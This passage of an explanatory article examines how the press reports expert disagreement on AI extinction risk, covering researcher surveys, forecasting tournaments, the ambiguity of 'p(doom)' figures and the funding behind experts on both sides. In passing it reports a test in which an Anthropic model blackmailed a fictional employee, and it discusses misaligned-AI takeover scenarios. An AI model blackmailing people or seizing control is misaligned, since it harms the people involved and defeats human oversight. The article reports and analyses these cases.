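The two teams also criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The second criticism applies more to the headlines than to the AI Impacts paper, which reports the variation at length. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent. The UCL team gives 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed were about 4 per cent of those invited.

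For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. In his analysis they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. The camps overlap more than a story pairing a warner with a dismisser would suggest. Some 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. A reporter looking for one expert on each side would probably leave these people out, although the two views are compatible.

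Another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to the UCL paper's summary, the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, who disagreed about whether self-improving AI could set off an explosion of progress and how risky that would be.

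The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts for predictions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. A story with two confident sources leaves out that uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence, so an executive does not represent experts in general well.

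The panel's results were easy to misread, even for the institute. It had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress by 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average guess was 23 per cent, which the report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But expecting 23 per cent of one's colleagues to choose a scenario isn't the same as giving it a 23 per cent chance. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording, according to a comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

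Nearly all of these answers date from before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the warnings that followed. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the two surveys don't measure how far opinion has moved, but a reporter who quotes the 2023 figures should at least give the year.

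### Why the climate comparison fits badly

McAllister and colleagues could call a climate story inaccurate because scientists had already measured the change it described, and nearly all of them agreed on the cause. Extinction by AI is a possible future event, and an unprecedented one. A researcher who puts its probability at 5 per cent hasn't said yes or no, so they don't clearly belong on either side of a debate.

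The probabilities also don't always refer to the same thing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three that researchers gave around the time of Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" covered the next ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent and gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only with neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These three researchers could disagree less than their numbers suggest.

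The other difficulty is deciding whose opinion to count. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main machine-learning venues, most of whom don't study extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that its list of venues left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Surveying only safety researchers would produce a very different result. Field asked respondents how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a five-point scale where 5 means strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, though Field had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

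Whether to give these specialists more weight depends on why they are worried. Field found that the least concerned respondents also knew least about safety research, and 63 per cent of his sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", an idea close to Hinton's argument about subgoals. People may become more worried as they learn the arguments, or only people who are already worried may bother to learn them. In the second case, a survey of safety researchers would partly reflect who chose to enter the field. Field's data fit both explanations. This is less of a problem for surveys of climate researchers, since a person can go into atmospheric physics without any view on what is warming the planet.

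An extreme case shows how much the choice of people matters. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, but the question's wording had also changed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

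### Ten researchers and two quotations

Suppose a reporter asks ten AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century. They answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they resemble the AI Impacts results.

The median is 5 per cent, because the two middle answers are both 5. The answers add up to 183, so the mean is 18.3 per cent. The researcher who answered 90 per cent accounts for almost half of the total. Without that answer, the mean falls to 10.3 per cent, while the median stays at 5.

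If the story quotes only the researcher at 90 per cent and one of the two at zero, both quotations are accurate, but readers hear from nobody in the middle, where seven of the ten researchers are. Readers who split the difference will arrive at 45 per cent, which only two of the ten would consider too low. The story may also leave the impression that AI researchers are sure of themselves, when most of these ten think extinction unlikely but can't rule it out. Picking two of the ten at random would produce one at 90 per cent and one at zero only about 4 per cent of the time.

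A reporter with room to quote only two researchers could choose the ones at 1 and 20 per cent. They still disagree a good deal, but two of their colleagues gave estimates lower than 1 per cent and two gave estimates higher than 20 per cent. Or the reporter could keep the original pair and add that six of the ten put the chance at 5 per cent or less, two at 10 or 20 per cent, and two at 50 per cent or more.

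### False balance in favour of whom?

People who worry about AI and people who think the worry is silly both accuse the press of false balance. On the worried side, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scepticism about science, and sorts the doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Field suggests that dismissing AI risk could delay policy and do damage, as climate scepticism did, though he adds that undue alarm also does harm. If they are right, quoting Yann LeCun opposite Geoffrey Hinton creates false balance, much like quoting an oil lobbyist opposite a climatologist.

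The surveys don't support the claim that AI risk sceptics are a fringe comparable to climate deniers. About 42 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction less than a 5 per cent chance, and 43 per cent of Field's sample thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Climate deniers have never had anything like that much support among climate scientists. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify the sceptics' arguments but don't count how many researchers accept them, so their typology can't show that the sceptics are a fringe.

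In 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had also criticised the AI Impacts survey, made the opposite accusation about *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in cinemas on 27 March. In the film, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks prominent people whether AI will ruin his child's future. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that the film rested on false balance because it gave people who warn about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the same standing as Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist.

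The film wasn't a one-against-one story, since Techdirt's own account of the cast includes seven people known for dire warnings, five critics of the harm AI already does, two enthusiasts and four executives from three AI companies. Weiss-Blatt cites no survey showing that researchers overwhelmingly reject the dire warnings, and the surveys suggest they don't. About 58 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 5 per cent or more.

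Weiss-Blatt has a better case against Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Only one in ten respondents gave such outcomes a chance of 25 per cent or more, even when the survey told them to assume that machines will surpass people at everything. A film that let viewers think his confidence was typical of worried researchers would mislead them. Weiss-Blatt wanted the film to mention its interviewees' more extreme positions, such as Connor Leahy's call for a 20-year pause, which would have helped viewers see where those people stand among their colleagues.

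Some of Weiss-Blatt's other complaints are about accuracy rather than balance. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". She replies that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before it did so. If she is right, that scene would mislead viewers even with a representative cast.

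Whether equal time favours the warner or the dismisser depends on what they are arguing about. It favours the warner if the question is whether AI will probably wipe out humanity, because the median researcher is much nearer to LeCun's zero than to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It favours the dismisser if the question is whether the danger deserves serious attention, because 70 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority and 77 per cent of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned. A 5 per cent chance of extinction means that extinction is unlikely, but it is still a very high risk. Many stories don't make clear which question their sources are answering.

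### Asking more people

In October 2025 The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five researchers *Does AI pose an existential risk?* and printed all their answers (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Three said no and two said yes. This format is fairer than a one-against-one story because nobody has to argue the opposing side and each person has room to give reasons.

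Five people are still too few to show what a field thinks. If 40 per cent of AI researchers would answer yes, a panel of five picked at random would have a yes majority about 32 per cent of the time. The yes-or-no question also hides some of the spread of opinion, since a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent could honestly give either answer. Asking each person for a probability and a time period as well would help.

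Quoting more experts doesn't improve a story if the reporter picks them for their conclusions. Zeteo gathered nine experts for *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) two days after Coxon's resignation, and all nine were warning that AI could kill everyone. Zeteo was honest about this in the headline, but the piece doesn't show how many other experts disagree. A reporter can avoid this problem by choosing the panel before finding out what its members think, then printing every answer, including the dull ones.

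Longer articles can report how many experts hold each view instead of quoting one expert on each side. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts the same list of questions in 2023 and early 2024. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. *Big Picture AI Safety* warns against assuming that the other ten disagreed, because not every subject came up in every interview. Nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. Even among people who had chosen to work on AI safety, the interviewer found more disagreement than outsiders might expect.

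A reporter with two quotations and an hour left can still add two sentences of survey results. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, and at least four in ten put it at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents also thought that advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

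## What does a reporter learn by asking for a p(doom)?

Reporters can also ask a source for their p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is a person's own estimate of how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe. People often give the number without saying what would count as a catastrophe or when it might happen.

### From forum comment to interview question

Tim Tyler, a programmer, was probably the first person to write "p(doom)", in a comment on LessWrong in May 2009. He meant the probability of the world ending from any cause. He complained that people had consistently overestimated it, and suggested that frightening people might be good marketing. One of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had got attention by printing a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*.

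Until 2023, the term was used mostly by forum members and AI researchers. That year OpenAI released GPT-4, and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. In July, Fast Company offered to help readers calculate their own scores, and the Australian broadcaster ABC wrote about the term, which had started as "a dark in-joke". In December the New York Times ran Kevin Roose's article "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". A few months later, guests at some Bay Area dinner parties were opening conversations by asking for each other's p(doom).

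By October 2026, p(doom) was "suddenly mainstream", according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). On 8 September, Evan Hubinger had given an estimate of above 10 per cent within a decade. The figure went straight into headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and Axios explained the term to its readers the next day.

Reporters like the question because any source can answer it in a few seconds, and they can print the answer without understanding the source's reasoning. Numbers are also easy to compare. The Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) took only a few lines to set the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent beside Musk's 20 per cent or so and Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent. Comparing their arguments would have taken much longer. Some reporters answer the question themselves, including Roose,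 who has said 5 to 15 per cent.

A percentage also sounds like the result of a calculation. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that journalists who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume it is an expert estimate. Hinton gave CNN a figure of 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026, but said that anybody who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner printed that warning with the figure, as more reporters should.

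### One set of beliefs, four answers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody will build human-level AI this century, including a 40 per cent chance within ten years. If it comes, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will take over from humans. If it takes over, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humans will die out. Her p(doom) depends on what the reporter asks:

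| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| If somebody builds human-level AI, will it take over? | 0.1 | 10% |
| Will AI take over this century? | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% |
| Will AI cause human extinction this century? | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 4% |
| Will AI cause human extinction within ten years? | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2% |

The arithmetic assumes that only human-level AI could take over, that it would do so soon after it arrived, and that an early arrival would be no more dangerous than a late one. All four of her answers are truthful. But if she answers the first question and the reporter writes that she sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, the story reports five times the risk she estimates for that period.

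Identical numbers can mislead too, because two sources may be talking about different events. If the reporter had asked her about a takeover within ten years, she would also have said 4 per cent (0.4 × 0.1).

In May 2023 the Independent reported in a headline that a "ChatGPT creator" saw a 50 per cent chance of AI ending in "doom". The source was Paul Christiano, and his 50 per cent was roughly the chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 per cent. Geoffrey Irving also gave a figure of 50 per cent, but his applied only if somebody builds superintelligence.

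*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in November 2026 that there was "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people going about life normally within a year. That could mean people were dead or enslaved, but it could also mean a major war had started, so a headline giving a 20% chance of extinction by November 2027 would be badly wrong.

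The time period gets lost as easily as the outcome. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticises the press for treating Hubinger's number as science. She quotes his "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later describes the number as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

"Doom" has at least three meanings on LessWrong alone. *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes the deaths of billions of people, the extinction of humanity, and the loss of much of the future's potential value. The third could happen without anyone dying. *Taboo P(doom)* says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe conflates extinction with losing control of most of the resources in the reachable universe. A source who means the loss of those resources could give a high p(doom) while expecting people on Earth to live comfortably,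 which few newspaper readers would guess.

Someone can also have two numbers for the same event. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people who worry about AI to drop the term, partly because they use it for so many different questions. King also distinguishes between a person's estimate based on the arguments alone and their final estimate. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50 per cent on his own reading of the arguments, and 10 to 20 per cent after taking everything into account, including other people's views. Two reporters who each quote a different one of these figures will give readers very different impressions of what he thinks.

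A single figure also doesn't show how unsure the source is. The imaginary researcher might be fairly confident that the chance of takeover is close to 10 per cent, or she might think it equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent, which also averages to 10. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns of his own best estimate of 1.6 per cent that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

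Surveys can cause the same confusion. Scribner's explainer on how AI could kill everyone included a chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" by 2030. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for dangerous AI capabilities. But the definition of catastrophic harm included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which one bad hurricane can cause.

### What happened when forecasters argued for four months

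Careful definitions help, but they don't make people agree. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two.

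*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger of engineered diseases, describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for another round of argument. Participants could earn money for persuading others.

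The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts about AI were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

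The specialists also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, "few minds were changed".

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everybody else was. The organisers think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would prove them wrong any time soon.

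There are also more mundane explanations. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Of the specialists, 42 per cent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the specialists' median isn't a reliable guide to what AI specialists in general believe.

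In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave their answers as odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction at about a millionth of the figure given by people who answered in percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" may say 1 per cent because it is the smallest percentage that comes to mind. An employee of the institute thought specialists and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this, which is plausible, but the size of the effect had surprised the organisers too. A reporter could ask for the answer both ways and see whether the two match.

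By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups had underestimated AI, though. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had put the chance of this at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' very low numbers, but only somewhat, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

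The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent.

Experts and superforecasters seem to disagree less about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel answered questions about AI harm in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

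Harford describes another project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. Their forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. The project also covers losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to observe these smaller losses, which may reveal something about the larger risks.

Prediction markets can also produce inconsistent probabilities. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes markets that gave a 56 per cent chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people and a 55 per cent chance of its killing at least 1,000, although any outcome that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

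### Do the numbers mean anything?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore p(doom) estimates. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

There are three ways to estimate the probability of an event. The first is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI and governments will behave. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

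Even a good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can judge how likely very rare events are. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better. Someone with an excellent record could therefore put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent without anyone noticing the error.

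They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people worried about AI are drawn to forecasting as well as to safety research. They object that governments might restrict AI because of numbers nobody can justify, but they don't mind forecasts as research, or forecasts of nearer things such as AI's effects on jobs.

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a number expresses how uncertain a person is. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an entry in a guide to AI safety, compares giving a p(doom) to giving a sports team a 20 per cent chance of beating opponents it has never played. The comparison is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. They think p(doom) estimates in particular are very unreliable.

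A reader commenting below their essay raised an objection that is harder to answer, asking how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They have also judged probabilities, without writing down the numbers. A government that leaves AI alone is also acting on some view of how dangerous it is.

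Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for rare or unprecedented events. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus and co-wrote the tournament paper, so she has a stake in the question. She argues that numbers let people check who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. That is true of progress, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

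Numbers can also reveal a disagreement that words would hide. The AI safety guide notes that "I'm optimistic" could mean a p(doom) below 1 per cent to one person and below 20 per cent to another. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people can't interpret the numbers, but if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known how far her idea of optimism was from theirs. They say 15 per cent is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015 per cent.

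On balance, a reporter who asks for a p(doom) learns something about the source and very little about the danger. The number can still be worth printing, as long as the reporter presents it as an opinion.

A p(doom) alone is also not much use for deciding what to do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average (0.001 × about 8.2 billion people). The calculation depends on how much their work would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't include.

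### Four follow-up questions

Harford credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, with two rules for a forecast that people can check: tie it to something measurable and set a deadline. A figure about AI needs a bit more than that, and a reporter can get most of it in another minute or two of interview:

- Which outcome do you mean? The source could choose between everyone dying, a large share of humanity dying, and people permanently losing control to AI. If they mean all of these together, the reporter should ask how much of the figure is extinction.
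- By when? Asking for two dates, such as 2036 and 2100, shows whether the source is worried about the next few years or the rest of the century.
- Conditional on what? The source may be assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, or that governments do nothing. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes that an asteroid forecast can simply leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product people will buy.
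- What would change it? McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters about this and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. A source who says that some test result in the next two years would halve the estimate has given readers something to watch for. If no event short of the catastrophe itself would change the number, readers should know that too.

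In his post, Hubinger answered the first two questions but didn't say what he assumed about regulation or what would change his mind. Reporters who based headlines on his 10 per cent figure could have asked him about both.

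## Should a story say who funds the experts it quotes?

Reporters can also ask sources who pays for their work. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who accused *The AI Doc* of false balance, thinks they should do so far more often. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she complains that stories about AI catastrophe rarely name the billionaires who fund many of the people giving the warnings. Her complaint is a good one, but she applies it only to people who warn about AI. People who play down the risk or oppose regulation have funders too, and the sums on both sides are now very large.

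### The money behind the warnings

The biggest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, much of it for causes unrelated to AI. It spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* it predicts more than $1 billion for 2026. Readers who remember the old name may not recognise the new one, so reporters should probably give both for a while.

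Some of the money goes to organisations whose staff appear in the news. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found that the Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, a few months before it published its statement on extinction. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. Experts from RAND and CSET later testified to Congress about AI's long-term dangers. RAND told Politico it has strict rules against funders influencing its conclusions. CSET said it chooses its own research and that some of its researchers emphasise the harm AI already does.

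Politico's main subject was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

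Fortune (2023) said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" goes a bit far, since Politico found many of the fellows' jobs on Horizon's own website. Congressional aides seldom speak to reporters under their own names, so the fellowships probably affect what senators say about AI more than which experts reporters quote. The fellows at RAND and CSET are more likely to be quoted, because think tanks want their researchers in the news.

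Moskovitz also had a financial tie to the industry, because in 2021 he joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic. He told Politico that he would put any returns back into philanthropy, and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy called the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees "misguided". The pledge removes most of his personal financial motive. But if Anthropic does well, his philanthropy has more to give away, so the organisations it supports could still gain.

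Readers may also learn very little from a funder's name. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, audited accounts available in the German parliament's lobbying register, list $45.2 million in contributions for 2025, more than twice the institute's 2024 revenue of $21.3 million reported in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. One donor, evidently the Lightcone Foundation, supplied 99 per cent of the 2025 revenue. The foundation gave $45,197,838, and the institute's executive director sits on its board. A reporter could truthfully write that the Lightcone Foundation funds the institute, and readers still wouldn't know whose money it was.

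The institute's best-known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch values his 2021 donation at $665.8 million, and BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute sold it for about $500 million, though he had expected at most $25 million. Buterin now says he is no longer closely aligned with the institute and criticises its turn towards political advocacy. A story that used his name to explain why the institute wants to prohibit superintelligence would mislead readers about both him and the institute.

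Safety groups also pay people who make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, it accuses AI companies of "recklessly racing unchecked", so applicants know what their funder believes. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid someone else to make.

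ControlAI also drew attention to AI risk by sponsoring an episode of Hank Green's science show. The sponsorship evidently didn't persuade Green, who told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### The money behind lighter regulation

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It wants one federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of political donations, shows $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. These four gave about 93 per cent of the $80.8 million the network raised.

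The network has announced a much larger total. By April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money for Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

The super PACs spend most of their money on campaigning. Their largest single target was Alex Bores, a candidate in a New York primary, and they spent $8.2 million opposing him. A reporter should mention the donations when quoting Andreessen or Brockman on whether AI needs stricter laws. The donations have no bearing on a professor who agrees with the network but has never taken its money.

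AI companies also fund groups that want tighter rules. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that supports such rules, Sledge (2026) reported in the Intercept article *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit linked to that network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. That total includes Anthropic's donations, so a reporter can't present it as the amount spent against regulation.

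Build American AI has also paid influencers. Taylor Lorenz, reporting for WIRED, discovered the campaign when the marketing agency running it invited her to take part. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the technology companies, quotes her article at length in its statement *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The agency offered creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. A sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". Two creators who post about family life labelled their videos as advertisements but didn't say who was paying.

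American viewers often can't tell whether an influencer was paid for an opinion. No federal rule requires influencers to disclose payments for political support, and only a few states have such rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found. Some creators said that campaigns had asked them to conceal the payments. Before quoting a creator as an ordinary worried parent, a reporter should therefore ask whether anyone paid for the opinion, whichever side it favours.

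### Universities, shares and present-harm research

Academic experts can have industry funding too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Some of the newer money for safety research also comes indirectly from the industry. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has begun making grants that cover the safety of AI models. These grants may be entirely proper, but the foundation benefits financially when OpenAI's value rises.

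Employees of AI companies commonly hold shares in their employer, and many keep them after they leave. Readers can guess that a chief executive has a stake, but they can't tell whether a former engineer whom a story calls an "independent researcher" has one. That engineer may own shares worth more than several years' salary or none at all, so the reporter has to ask. Shares can also make a source more credible if the source, like Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing them to speak freely.

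Researchers who study the harm AI already does also have funders. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Open Society. These foundations promote social causes, but they don't obviously make money if the public worries more about discrimination than about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the AI Impacts survey, works for Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing AI models, so it would have a stake in any rule that restricted sharing. Reporters normally name her employer, but they don't mention most experts' grants.

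### What the codes require

Journalism codes are fairly vague about disclosing experts' funding. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters that the public is entitled to as much information as possible to judge a source's reliability and motives, but it doesn't specify grants or shares. The BBC's 2019 editorial guidelines are more explicit. Under them, staff should not assume that academics, charities and think tanks are unbiased, and should give appropriate information about contributors' affiliations, funding and viewpoints when it is relevant. Programme makers are left to decide what is relevant.

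Science journals go into much more detail. Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors that requires authors to say who supported the work, however long ago, and to list grants, consulting fees, shares and similar ties from the previous 36 months. Journals have space to print these declarations and reporters can copy from them, but safety researchers who publish elsewhere may not provide any.

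### What disclosure does to trust

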